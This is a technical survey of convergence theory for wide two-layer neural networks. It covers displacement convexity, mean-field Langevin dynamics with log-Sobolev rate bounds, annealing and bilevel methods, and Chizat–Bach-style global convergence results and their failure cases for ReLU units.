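Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2020), in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity*, found a case where displacement convexity holds, at least in a limit. Each unit computes a bump of width δ around a centre θ in the input space. The output weights are all equal and fixed, because fitting them is already a convex problem, and training moves only the centres. The inputs are uniform on a bounded convex region. The target y(x) is non-negative, integrates to 1 and is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards by at least α in every direction.

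The network's output is the density ρ of the centres, blurred by the bump. As δ tends to zero the blur disappears, the output at x becomes ρ(x), and the average squared error becomes, apart from a constant factor,

∫ (y − ρ)² dx = ∫ ρ² dx − 2∫ yρ dx + ∫ y² dx.

The last term does not depend on ρ. The middle term is an average over centres of −2y, which is convex because y is concave. The term ∫ρ² needs an argument, which is short in one dimension. Let T(x) be the destination of the centre that starts at x. By time t, the centres near x have spread out by the factor (1 − t) + tT′(x), so their density has been divided by it, and

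∫ ρₜ² dx = ∫ ρ₀(x)² / ((1 − t) + tT′(x)) dx.

T never decreases, because the optimal pairing on a line keeps the centres in order. The denominator is therefore positive and linear in t, so its reciprocal is convex in t, and so is the integral. McCann proved the corresponding result in higher dimensions.

The limiting error is thus strongly displacement convex, so it falls at least as fast as e^(−2αt) under its Wasserstein gradient flow. Javanmard and colleagues extend this result to stochastic gradient descent. With high probability, the error after k steps of size ε is at most its starting value times e^(−2αkε), plus some extra terms. These terms vanish when the small noise they add to the steps is negligible and the width goes to infinity and ε to zero before δ goes to zero. The rate depends only on the curvature α, not on the input dimension d.

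The order of the limits matters because the error is not displacement convex for any small positive δ. Its pairwise term depends on how much two bumps overlap, which is largest when they coincide and zero when they are far apart, so it is not a convex function of the distance between them. The curvature of this term grows as the bumps narrow, while that of the target stays the same. The proof therefore has to show that the flow for small δ stays close to the limiting flow. It gives no rate for this approximation, and the bound on the error from finite width contains a factor exponential in δ^−(d+2) times the training time. With one input and δ = 1/20, δ^−(d+2) is 8,000, so the bound is useless at any practical width.

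The experiments gave much better results than the bound guarantees. With 200 units, one input and no added noise, the error fell exponentially, as predicted, then levelled off at a small value that was lower for narrower bumps. A non-concave target with two humps gave similar results, so displacement convexity cannot fully explain why training succeeds here. With only 20 units, narrowing the bumps made the fit worse because they left much of the interval uncovered. Javanmard and colleagues describe the close agreement at moderate width as an open problem.

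### Two ways out

Displacement convexity is rare, so general convergence proofs need another way to get from stationarity to optimality. If units are present at every weight setting, stationarity means that ∇V is zero everywhere, so V is constant and the optimality condition holds.

Noise in the training steps puts units everywhere. With the entropy term that represents it, the dissipation identity becomes

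dQ/dt = −∫ ‖∇(V + λ₃ ln p)‖² p dz.

The density is positive everywhere as soon as training starts, so the right side is zero only if V + λ₃ ln p is constant over the whole space. This condition is the equation for the Gibbs optimum. Mei and colleagues use this to prove convergence for bounded, smooth units.

The alternative is to start with the units spread widely enough and train without noise. At any finite time the flow maps the space of weights continuously onto itself, so a population of units that fills the space at the start still fills it. The units can still gather at a few points as time goes to infinity, so the proofs also rely on trainable output weights. If the flow approached a non-optimal limit, V would be negative in some region, and the units there would keep increasing the size of their output weights, which contradicts convergence to that limit. Chizat and Bach proved theorems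 of this kind, and Petit and colleagues extend them to smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU, although they still assume that the flow converges. Trainable output weights remove the failure in the two-peak example. While the output is below 1, the units on both peaks increase their output weights, and the error goes to zero without any unit crossing the valley.

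## When does gradient descent with noise reach the optimum, and how fast?

An infinitely wide network trained with Gaussian noise converges to the unique optimum for that noise level from almost any starting distribution. But the guaranteed speed shrinks exponentially as the noise gets weaker, and only weak noise brings the optimum close to the lowest value of loss plus weight decay. Most work on the subject since 2022 tries to reduce this trade-off.

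### How noise becomes an entropy penalty

In noisy gradient descent, each unit takes a gradient step and then a small random one:

z ← z − η∇V(z) + √(2λ₃η) ξ,

where z = (θ, u) holds all the weights of the unit, η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The noise has variance 2λ₃η in each coordinate. Variances of independent steps add up, so over one unit of time, which takes 1/η steps, the noise contributes a variance of 2λ₃ however small η is.

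The derivation of the continuity equation followed the average of a smooth function φ over the units. The noise is zero on average, so it affects φ only through the second-order term of the expansion, which is half the variance times the sum of the second derivatives, ∇²φ. This adds λ₃∫∇²φ p dz to the rate at which the average changes, and integration by parts gives

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇V) + λ₃∇²p = ∇·(p∇(V + λ₃ ln p)),

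where the last step uses ∇p = p∇ln p.

This is the continuity equation with V replaced by V + λ₃ ln p, which is the first variation of the objective with entropy, up to a constant. The noise therefore changes the population in the same way as a steady push away from crowded regions. Noisy training is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the full objective, called mean-field Langevin dynamics. If there is no loss, the output weights shrink at rate λ₁ while the noise spreads them, and their variance settles at λ₃/λ₁, as in the Gibbs formula.

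In a network with m hidden units, the gradient for each unit contains a factor of 1/m, so the gradient step needs a factor of m to cancel it. The noise needs no such factor. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2022) includes the factor m in the gradient step, but Fang and colleagues' printed algorithm omits it. Taken literally, that algorithm behaves as if the entropy term had strength mλ₃ instead of λ₃. With 1,000 units and λ₃ = 0.001, the strength would be 1.

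### Why the limit must be the optimum

By the dissipation identity, the objective falls at a rate equal to the average of ‖∇(V + λ₃ ln p)‖² over the units. This rate must come arbitrarily close to zero late in training. If it were exactly zero, p would be the Gibbs optimum p*, because noise makes p positive everywhere.

The rest of the proof shows that a rate close to zero implies a distribution close to p*. This could fail if, for example, units drifted off to infinity, but weight decay prevents that, as it did in the proof that an optimum exists. Since the objective never rises, the average of ‖z‖² stays below a fixed bound, so the distributions at late times have at least one limit.

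A small average gradient might also hide a large difference between two distant groups of units. Fang and colleagues, following Mei and colleagues, rule this out by rewriting the rate as

4λ₃² ∫ ‖∇√(p e^{V/λ₃})‖² e^{−V/λ₃} dz.

The square root is constant exactly when p is the Gibbs distribution of V. A Poincaré inequality states that a function with a small average squared gradient is nearly constant. Gaussian distributions satisfy one, and e^{−V/λ₃} is at least a fixed multiple of a Gaussian, so the square root must approach a constant. The limit is then the Gibbs distribution of its own V, which makes it p*. Between two nearby times, the units move a root-mean-square distance of at most √(elapsed time × fall in the objective), so the whole trajectory converges, not just a subsequence of times.

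Fang and colleagues prove that the density p is positive using a lower bound on ln p that falls quadratically with distance. Their proof needs a starting density that is positive everywhere, which they wrongly infer from the assumption that the starting objective is finite. A uniform distribution on a ball has a finite objective but zero density outside the ball. The theorem still holds, because diffusion immediately makes any density positive, and a Gaussian starting density is positive anyway.

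The two papers prove convergence under different conditions.

| | Mei and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a unit | Bounded and smooth | u h(θ, x), where h grows at most linearly in θ |
| Loss | Squared, with bounded targets | Convex, with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative |
| Regulariser | Equal weight decay on all weights, plus entropy | Weight decay on each layer, plus entropy |
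| Start | Finite objective | Finite objective |
| Finite networks | Covered by a further theorem | Not covered |
| Speed | No explicit rate | No explicit rate |

Mei and colleagues need bounded units because their proof passes to the limit with bounded test functions. Fang and colleagues allow unbounded units. If the mean square of each feature over the data is at most B², a unit contributes at most B|u| on average, and the bound on the average of ‖z‖² then limits the total contribution of units farther than R from the origin to order 1/R. This extension covers tanh and sigmoid networks with trainable output weights, but Fang and colleagues only sketch why a finite network follows the limiting equation.

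Neither theorem gives the training time. Mei and colleagues show that it does not depend on the width. They remark that their proof suggests a time exponential in the number of weights per unit, and that one can construct examples with constant time and others with exponential time.

### An exponential rate from the log-Sobolev inequality

For a given p, let p̂ be the distribution proportional to e^{−V/λ₃}, where V is the first variation at p without entropy. Nitanda and colleagues call it the proximal Gibbs distribution. The units would settle into p̂ if V stopped changing, and p̂ coincides with p only at the optimum. Since V + λ₃ ln p equals λ₃ ln(p/p̂) plus a constant, the dissipation identity becomes

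dQ/dt = −λ₃² ∫ ‖∇ln(p/p̂)‖² p dz.

A distribution p̂ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0 if, for every p,

KL(p‖p̂) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ ‖∇ln(p/p̂)‖² p dz.

In words, any population far from p̂ must have steep slopes relative to it. The constant is tiny when p̂ has two dense clumps with almost nothing between them, because a population with the right shape inside each clump but the wrong share in each is far from p̂ yet has almost no slope relative to it.

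The last ingredient links the divergence to the objective. The loss plus weight decay is convex in p, so it lies above its linear approximation at p. Adding the entropy of q gives a lower bound on Q(q) for every q, and this bound is smallest at q = p̂, where it equals Q(p) − λ₃KL(p‖p̂). Hence

Q(p) − Q(p*) ≤ λ₃ KL(p‖p̂).

This is the other half of the "entropy sandwich" of Chizat. Suppose every p̂ that occurs satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same α. Chaining the three relations gives

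d/dt [Q(p) − Q(p*)] ≤ −2αλ₃² KL(p‖p̂) ≤ −2αλ₃ [Q(p) − Q(p*)],

and therefore

Q(p_t) − Q(p*) ≤ e^{−2αλ₃t} [Q(p₀) − Q(p*)].

Chizat, and independently Nitanda and colleagues, found this argument in early 2022. Earlier proofs of a rate required strong regularisation, but this one works for any λ₃ > 0. The argument is simple because convexity keeps the objective gap at or below λ₃ times the divergence from the current p̂, even though p̂ moves during training.

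Nitanda and colleagues also analyse steps of finite size. After k steps of size η, the gap is at most e^{−αλ₃ηk} times its starting value, plus an error of order η/(αλ₃). Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of ln(1/ε)/(εα²λ₃²) steps. A smaller α increases this number because it slows convergence at a given step size and also requires smaller steps.

The same paper gives a practical way to check convergence. Every convex training problem on n examples has a dual problem with n unknowns, whose value never exceeds the minimum of the original objective. Nitanda and colleagues prove that the difference between Q(p) and the matching dual value is λ₃KL(p‖p̂), which bounds Q(p) − Q(p*) without requiring Q(p*). They trained 1,000 tanh units on 1,000 examples with five inputs, generated by a sigmoid network, with decay and entropy strengths of 0.01. The primal and dual values were close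 by the end of training. They had to estimate the entropy from the positions of the units, which is reasonable with five inputs but becomes unreliable with hundreds.

### The price of weak noise

Bakry and Émery proved that α is at least κ if −ln p̂ curves upwards by at least κ in every direction. With weight decay alone, and λ₁ = λ₂ = λ, the curvature is λ/λ₃ and the rate 2αλ₃ is 2λ, whatever the noise.

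The loss disrupts the curvature, which is usually handled with the perturbation bound of Holley and Stroock. If a density is multiplied by a factor whose logarithm varies by at most D, the constant α shrinks by at most a factor of e^{−D}. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) gives an example where this works well. A uniform distribution on a convex set of diameter R has no curvature, but if we compare it with a Gaussian of curvature κ restricted to the set, the logarithm of their ratio varies by at most κR²/2. This gives α ≥ κe^{−κR²/2}, and choosing κ = 2/R² makes the bound 2/(eR²), or about 0.74 for a set of diameter 1.

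For a network the perturbation is the loss part of V divided by λ₃. If the loss part varies over a range of length Δ, then

α ≥ (λ/λ₃) e^{−Δ/λ₃}, and the guaranteed rate is 2λ e^{−Δ/λ₃}.

The logistic loss has a derivative of at most 1 in absolute value, so Δ is at most 1 if each unit's contribution stays between −½ and ½. The table uses Δ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Noise strength λ₃ | Factor e^{−Δ/λ₃} | Guaranteed time to halve the gap |
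|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 76,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 9 × 10⁴³ |

Higher accuracy requires a smaller λ₃, towards the bottom of the table. For 100-pixel images, keeping the excess loss plus weight decay under 0.01 required λ₃ of about 0.0002, which makes the factor e^{−5000}, or about 10^{−2171}. In general, λ₃ must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of weights per unit, so the 1/λ₃ in the exponent grows in proportion to that number. This accounts for the exponential time that Mei and colleagues expected.

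Part of this slowness is real. In the earlier example of a feature with two peaks, units that start on the lower peak stay there without noise. While all units are there, the output is ½ and V = −h, whose values span a range of length 1. With noise, a unit can cross the valley by climbing from V = −½ to V = 0, which typically takes a time that grows like e^{0.5/λ₃}. At λ₃ = 0.05 this is about 22,000, whereas the factor e^{−1/λ₃} suggests 5 × 10⁸. As units cross, the output rises towards 1 and the barrier, which equals 1 minus the output, shrinks, so later units cross much faster than the first ones. A bound that must hold for every population cannot reflect this speed-up.

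### Standard units with trainable output weights

Chizat and Nitanda et al. both assume bounded, smooth units, which excludes the standard unit u h(θ, x). Zhang et al. point out that the curvature of this unit in θ grows in proportion to |u|, while that of weight decay is constant. For large u, the loss part of V can therefore outweigh the penalty, and no finite Δ exists.

They solve this with a stronger penalty. If it grows like the fourth power of the weights, its curvature dominates outside some ball, so the non-convexity is confined to the ball and the Holley–Stroock bound applies. With a more delicate argument they need only cubic growth, such as ordinary weight decay plus a small multiple of ‖z‖³. Convergence is then exponential however weak the penalty. But for the fourth-power penalty, their bound on the rate contains a factor e^{−C/λ₃}, where C depends on the size of the ball and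 the smoothness of V, so the guaranteed rate is still exponentially small when the noise is weak. They left open whether plain weight decay is enough, and said they knew of no rate for that case.

For bounded features such as tanh, and a loss with a bounded derivative, a short calculation shows that plain weight decay is enough. Recall that a(θ) is the average over the data of the loss derivative times the feature. Put v = u + a(θ)/λ₁. Completing the square gives

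p̂ ∝ exp(−[λ₁v² + λ₂‖θ‖² − a(θ)²/λ₁] / (2λ₃)).

In the variables (θ, v), the two parts are independent. The v part is Gaussian, and the θ part is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor whose logarithm varies by at most A²/(2λ₁λ₃), where A is the largest possible |a(θ)|. Both therefore satisfy log-Sobolev inequalities. Returning from v to u shifts each output weight by a function of θ with a bounded slope, say at most G/λ₁, and this divides the constant by at most (1 + G/λ₁)². The guaranteed rate is

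2 min(λ₁, λ₂ e^{−A²/(2λ₁λ₃)}) / (1 + G/λ₁)².

The exponent now contains λ₁ as well as λ₃, so weak decay on the output weights also slows the guaranteed convergence. With A = 1, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 0.05, the exponential factor is e^{−100}. The calculation does not cover ReLU units, for which a(θ) can grow with ‖θ‖.

### Reducing the noise slowly

Simulated annealing starts with strong noise, which moves units around quickly, and then weakens it so that the entropy penalty fades. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal.

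The convergence speed depends mainly on the factor e^{−Δ/λ₃}. If λ₃ = C/ln t at time t, this factor is t^{−Δ/C}. When C is larger than Δ, the sum of these rates over time is infinite, so the influence of the starting distribution still vanishes. The target p* moves as λ₃ changes, but λ₃ changes at a speed of about C/(t ln² t), which is slower than t^{−Δ/C}, so the distribution can track p*. If the noise falls much faster, the convergence rate shrinks too quickly and units stay in whichever valley they occupy. Chizat proves that annealed mean-field Langevin dynamics converge for a suitable decay of the noise.

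By the theorem, training with decreasing noise reaches the optimum of the objective without the entropy term, which training with fixed noise does not. But with C just above Δ = 1, λ₃ falls to 0.05 only when ln t = 20, or t ≈ 5 × 10⁸. Waiting for the noise to fall takes about as long as training at low noise from the start.

### Optimising the output weights exactly

The bilevel method, which Wang and colleagues analyse for signed measures, keeps the output weights optimal for the current features and adds noise only to the input weights. Training then follows the Wasserstein gradient flow of J(ρ) + λ₃∫ρ ln ρ dθ, where J(ρ) is the lowest objective value attainable with the feature distribution ρ. J is convex in ρ, so the log-Sobolev argument applies unchanged.

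For squared loss each step is explicit. With the kernel matrix K of the current features, the best output weights are

ω(θ) = Σᵢ cᵢ h(θ, xᵢ), where c = (K + (nλ₁/2) I)⁻¹ y.

The first variation of J is (λ₂/2)‖θ‖² − (λ₁/2)ω(θ)², so each unit moves by

θ ← θ + η[λ₁ω(θ)∇ω(θ) − λ₂θ] + √(2λ₃η) ξ.

Units move towards features with large output weights, positive or negative. Solving for c at every step takes time cubic in the number of examples or units, whichever is smaller.

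The bilevel method and ordinary noisy training have the same optimal features and compute the same function at the optimum. In the joint problem, the output weights have the same Gaussian spread at every θ, so the spread adds only a constant to the objective, leaving J(ρ) plus the entropy of ρ to minimise. In a finite network, the bilevel method has the advantage of noise-free output weights.

Eliminating the output weights also gives better control of the potential. The potential contains ω², and λ₁ω² = a²/λ₁. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a(θ)² is at most 4s² times the mean squared error, where s is the largest root mean square of a feature over the data. Hence

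(λ₁/2) ω(θ)² ≤ (2s²/λ₁) J(ρ).

The result does not require a bound on the loss derivative, so it covers squared loss directly. The loss part of the potential also shrinks as the objective falls, which allows a faster noise schedule.

Wang and colleagues prove convergence for such a schedule when the input weights lie on a bounded surface such as a sphere. The schedule starts with λ₃ = 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface, and halves the noise in each of about log₂(1/(δJ*)) rounds, where J* is the lowest value of J and δ sets the accuracy. Suppose 2s²/λ₁ = 1, the starting objective is 1 and the final noise is 0.005. Training at this noise from the start gives a worst-case factor of e^{−200}. If the noise instead decreases with the objective, so that J never exceeds 10λ₃, the factor never falls below e^{−10}.

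The theorem guarantees only that the objective comes within a fixed multiple of J*. Entropy keeps J above its minimum by about dλ₃/2, so the ratio of J to λ₃ cannot stay much below d/2, and the guarantee still worsens exponentially with the dimension. For learning a single neuron, Wang and colleagues prove a rate that depends polynomially on the dimension and the noise, but only for distributions that start close to the optimum.

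### Rates near the optimum and rates without the log-Sobolev constant

The distribution p̂ changes during training, so a constant that holds for the worst p̂ can be far too pessimistic later on. In the tanh example with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 0.01, the loss derivative is −1.52 while the output is 0, and the exponent A²/(2λ₁λ₃) is about 1,160. At the optimum, the derivative is about −0.155 and the exponent is about 12. Even an exponent of 12 overstates the difficulty, because V rises by only about 0.02, or 2λ₃, between its two lowest points.

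Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, show that the convergence rate close to the optimum is set by the optimum's Poincaré constant. This is the largest κ for which the variance of any function is at most 1/κ times its average squared gradient. It is never smaller than the log-Sobolev constant, so the new rate is at least as fast as the previously known asymptotic rate, and they prove that it is sharp. Their proof does not require the dynamics to be a gradient flow, so it extends to games in which one population minimises an objective and another maximises it. Weak noise with a high barrier still makes the Poincaré constant exponentially small, and the result does not bound the time needed to get near the optimum.

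Another approach aims only for a low loss, rather than the optimal distribution. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) studies finite networks of any fixed depth, trained on squared loss with noise and with weight decay proportional to the noise. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor above zero, at a rate that does not depend on the noise strength. Noise and weight decay alone would keep the weights in their starting Gaussian distribution, and the loss moves them towards that Gaussian multiplied by a factor that favours low loss. The proof shows that the weights never become too improbable under the starting distribution, so a property that holds with high probability at the start holds throughout training. The argument uses this for a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel,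 a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. This eigenvalue controls how fast gradient descent can reduce the error.

This is consistent with the exponential times above, because the loss can reach its floor long before the units have found their equilibrium shares in separate valleys, and only the equilibrium determines which features the network has. Up to logarithms, the result requires an inverse noise strength of at least order n and a width at least n times that, so the width has to grow like n². It also assumes well-separated inputs and a smooth activation that is bounded in the last hidden layer. In the paper's experiments, the gradients of the outputs moved away from their starting values, so the networks were not confined to the kernel regime. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper also proves that the loss goes to zero if the noise is eventually switched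 off.

Chen, Nitanda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression*, study a method for estimating causal effects in which one network predicts the output of another. The inner problem has no closed-form solution, unlike the ridge regression in the bilevel method. They prove that noisy training reaches the global optimum even though the outer objective is not convex in the distribution, under an extra condition on the regularisation. On a benchmark for evaluating decision policies from recorded data, their method matched and sometimes beat the leading method of the same kind, which solves a ridge regression inside the training loop.

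Except for the theorem of Tsipory and colleagues, these rates are for infinitely wide networks, and how useful they are for a finite network depends on how long it stays close to the infinite-width limit. *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) proves the best possible error for this approximation at all times, but only when the units interact weakly and the objective is strongly displacement convex.

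## When does gradient descent without noise reach the optimum?

Without noise to spread units everywhere, a region of weight settings contains units only if they started there or training moved them there. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if an infinitely wide network starts with its units suitably spread and the distribution of units converges, the limit is a global optimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the distribution converges, and it gives no training time.

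### What the theorem assumes

The loss must be convex and differentiable in the network's outputs, as the squared and logistic losses are. The conditions on the hidden units, the penalty and the initialisation come in two versions.

| | ReLU type (2-homogeneous) | Sigmoid type (partially 1-homogeneous) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a unit | Scaling all its weights by c > 0 scales it by c² | Scaling u by c scales it by c; the feature is bounded |
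| Penalty | None, or one that also scales by c², such as weight decay on both layers | None, or \|u\| times a bounded function of θ |
| Start | Lies within a ball and separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one | Has \|u\| ≤ r and separates u = −r from u = r |
| Simplest example | Weight vectors (θ, u) covering a whole sphere | u = 0 for all units, with θ spread over the whole space |

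A set separates two regions if every continuous path from one to the other crosses it. For example, a circle around the origin separates the origin from everything outside the circle. A finite set of points in the plane can't separate regions, because a path can go around each point. Only an infinitely wide network can therefore meet the condition exactly. For finite networks, the theorem implies that if the starting weights approximate a distribution that meets the condition ever more closely as the width grows, the objective tends to its lowest value as width and time go to infinity, in either order.

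The first variation V, restricted to the unit sphere (ReLU type) or to u = ±1 (sigmoid type), must also satisfy a technical condition. Close to any value that the restricted function takes, there must be a level at which its gradient is non-zero everywhere on the level set. Sard's theorem guarantees this for functions with enough derivatives, and the known exceptions are artificial.

### Why a bad limit is unstable

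In the ReLU case V(cz) = c²V(z), with z = (θ, u). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

z·∇V(z) = 2V(z).

At a stationary limit, ∇V is zero at every unit, so V is zero there too. This rules out stationary distributions whose units have different values of V. The limit can fail to be optimal only if V is negative at a point with no units.

Suppose V ≤ −η‖z‖² in some cone of directions. While the distribution stays close to the limit, V changes little, and a unit in the cone satisfies

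d‖z‖²/dt = −2z·∇V = −4V(z) ≥ 2η‖z‖².

The unit's weights grow exponentially. The unit stays in the cone because its direction moves downhill on V, and because the technical condition lets us choose η so that the slope of V is non-zero everywhere on the cone's edge.

The support of the initial distribution surrounds the origin, so it meets every ray from the origin. Because the flow is continuous, this remains true at any finite time. A positive share of the units is therefore in the cone, and the average of ‖z‖² grows without limit. This contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges, so the limit cannot be non-optimal.

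Doubling all the weights of a ReLU unit is equivalent to replacing it with four copies, so scaling up a unit's weights has the same effect as adding units on the mixture path.

For sigmoid-type units without a penalty, V = u a(θ), where a(θ) is the loss derivative times the feature, averaged over the data. In a region where a ≤ −η, a positive output weight u grows at a rate of about η or more, while the unit's input weights move downhill on a, deeper into the region. This linear growth is enough for the contradiction.

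Units with u < 0 are harder to control, because their input weights move uphill on a and may leave the region before u turns positive. Chizat and Bach therefore consider a local minimum θ₀ of a, where the slope is zero. The input weights of a unit at θ₀ with u = −M barely change while u rises to zero, which takes time at most about 2M/η. The separation condition ensures that such a unit exists, because the line of settings (θ₀, u) crosses the band from one side to the other.

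### Why squared weight decay on tanh units is different

The condition on the penalty is a real restriction, because it rules out squared weight decay on the output weights of tanh or sigmoid units. In the earlier example, where a feature has peaks of heights ½ and 1 and the target is 1, making the output weights trainable brings the error to zero when there is no penalty.

Suppose we add weight decay with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0, and all units start with u = 0, half on each side of the valley. Each unit climbs the peak on its side. Its output weight settles where the gradient of the loss balances the decay, at 1.48 on the higher peak and 0.74 on the lower one. The output is 0.926 and the objective is 0.074, while the optimum, with every unit on the higher peak, has an objective of 0.048. V has a local minimum at each of the two settings, so no unit moves between them, even at infinite width.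 V is lower at the higher peak, but no output weight can grow without limit, because the squared penalty eventually exceeds the gain from a larger weight.

A penalty 0.1|u| removes the failure. The optimal output is then 0.95, where the loss derivative is −0.1. At the higher peak, the loss pushes the output weights up exactly as strongly as the penalty pushes them down. At the lower peak, the loss pushes only half as strongly, so the output weights there shrink to zero. Those at the higher peak double to 1.9 to compensate. The penalty is the same for one unit with output weight 1.9 as for two with 0.95, so it doesn't matter that half the units are on the wrong side.

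For ReLU units, weight decay on both layers scales correctly, so the theorem's condition on the penalty holds. This fits the earlier result that such decay acts as an ℓ1 penalty.

### Ordinary ReLU units

Despite its name, the ReLU case does not cover an ordinary ReLU network, because the proof needs differentiable units. The gradient of u max(θ·x, 0) with respect to θ is ux when θ·x > 0 and zero when θ·x < 0. Averaging over smoothly distributed inputs removes this jump everywhere except at θ = 0, where a tiny change in θ can switch the unit from being active on one half of the inputs to being active on the opposite half while u stays large.

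Chizat and Bach repair this by replacing each input weight θᵢ with its signed square θᵢ|θᵢ| and fixing the output weight at +1 or −1. The network can still represent the same functions, and scaling θ by c still scales each hidden unit's contribution by c². The gradient now contains a factor |θᵢ|, so it vanishes at θ = 0.

When each weight is replaced by a signed square, θ|θ|, gradient descent follows a different path from gradient descent on an ordinary ReLU network. The stated conditions also require only that the inputs have finite second moments, which is not enough for a finite dataset because the units can still have kinks. For example, on the input (1, −1) a unit computes max(θ₁|θ₁| − θ₂|θ₂|, 0), which has a kink at θ = (1, 1).

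Wojtowytsch treats the ordinary parameters in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020). For a ReLU unit without weight decay, θ·∂V/∂θ and u ∂V/∂u are equal, because both equal V. Hence

d/dt (‖θ‖² − u²) = 0,

where θ includes the bias. A unit that starts with |u| ≤ ‖θ‖ keeps this property throughout training, so u must be small whenever θ is small, and the discontinuity at θ = 0 does no harm.

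The theorem assumes that the inputs have a smooth distribution, such as one with a density that decays fast enough, and that units start in every open cone of directions with |u| < ‖θ‖. The condition on the units holds, for example, if θ is uniform on the unit sphere and u is uniform between −1 and 1. The loss must be convex with a bounded derivative, though the squared loss is allowed if the data are bounded. The expected loss then tends to the lowest value that any function could achieve if and only if V converges to a single limit, which must be zero.

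This weakens the assumption that the distribution converges. V always converges along some sequence of times, so the only question is whether every such sequence gives the same limit. The optimum may not exist either. For example, a network with finite weights is a Lipschitz function, so it can't exactly match a target with a jump, but its loss can still approach the infimum.

By the earlier bound on how far units travel, the average of ‖z‖² grows more slowly than linearly. But if V had a single non-zero limit, that average would grow exponentially, by the growth argument of Chizat and Bach, so V cannot have such a limit.

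The proof also uses a version of the technical condition on slopes, which Wojtowytsch proves for inputs with two coordinates and shows may fail for eight or more. Without this condition, the loss reaches its minimum if and only if V tends to zero. That is much less informative, because V = 0 everywhere is the optimality condition.

### What happens when units start in too few directions

Training can fail to reach the optimum at any width if the initial distribution of units is too concentrated. Take two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and ReLU units u max(θx, 0) without bias. Suppose every unit starts with θ > 0 and |u| < θ. Then θ² − u² is positive and never changes during training, so θ stays positive and every unit outputs 0 at x = −1. The network fits the first example but not the second, leaving an average squared error of ½ even with infinitely many units.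 At this limit V is negative for units with u > 0 and θ < 0, but the distribution contains no such units. Including some of them at the start brings the error to zero.

A finite network has a milder form of the same weakness. Wojtowytsch points out that a distribution concentrated on m weight settings stays on at most m during training, so it cannot converge to an optimum that needs more.

### Very small starting weights

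A ReLU network can also lose its spread during training, as Boursier and Flammarion showed in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (2024). Their theorem concerns a family of datasets with three examples. One member has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. ReLU units with a bias can fit it exactly:

max(0.1 − x, 0) + 1.11 max(x, 0).

However, if the starting weights are small enough, a network of any width converges to the least-squares line on the training inputs. For these data, the line is the constant 0.7, and the average squared error is 0.18. How small the weights must be depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also holds for infinitely many units.

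While all the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero and the pull on each unit is nearly constant. A unit's direction changes quickly, while its size takes a time to grow that increases like the logarithm of 1/(starting scale). Every unit with a positive output weight that responds to at least one example therefore turns towards the same direction before it grows. For these data, units in that direction respond to all three inputs. Together they act as a single linear function, which grows until it matches the least-squares fit.

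At that point the targets minus the outputs are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A unit with a positive output weight that responds only to x = 0.9 would reduce the error, so V is negative there, but no units with positive output weights are left in that region. Units with negative output weights remain but cannot help, because every ReLU unit has a non-negative correlation with these residuals.

With a smooth activation, the region could not empty in finite time, because the velocity would vary continuously and some units near any point where it vanishes would barely have moved. With ReLU and finitely many examples, the velocity jumps as soon as a unit begins to respond to an example. A unit that only just responds to x = 0.9 is already pulled away at full strength, so the whole region empties in a bounded time. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the ReLU result with a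 condition only on the initial distribution of weights, which must have a density. The three-example dataset shows that the distribution of the inputs matters as well.

The failure also depends on the initial weights and the activation function. Boursier and Flammarion assume |u| ≥ ‖θ‖ initially, which fixes the sign of every output weight. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign early in training, and training reaches zero error on these three examples. Leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, also reach zero error at infinite width, because some units turn arbitrarily slowly. At any fixed width, they fail too if the initial weights are small enough. In an experiment on a larger dataset, ReLU training failed even without the assumption on |u|. The trained network was equivalent to one with 5 units, while an exact fit needed 8.

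Larger starting weights avoid this trap, but if they are too large the network enters the kernel regime. Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate scale, which is harder to analyse than either extreme.

Missing the lowest training loss can improve predictions. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies noisy data from a linear function of d inputs. If the number of examples is at least of order d³ ln d and the starting weights are small, a ReLU network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution. It does not fit the noise in the training targets, though a wide network could, and it predicts almost as well as possible on new data. This is consistent with Wojtowytsch's theorem, which concerns the expected loss under a smooth distribution of inputs, because the linear function minimises that loss.

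More data leads to worse fits because the units turn towards fewer directions. With many examples, the pull on each unit is close to its average over the whole data distribution, and for a linear target this average turns units towards only one or two directions. If the inputs are orthogonal, which requires n ≤ d, there are of order 2ⁿ directions, and the units stay much more varied.

### Does the flow converge?

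Chizat and Bach do not expect a bounded gradient flow to keep moving without converging, but they could not rule it out. Gradient flow can circle forever without converging, even on a smooth function of two variables. The usual convergence proofs require the flow to stay in a compact set and the objective to satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat the objective can be near a stationary point. Neither condition can be assumed in general for these objectives.

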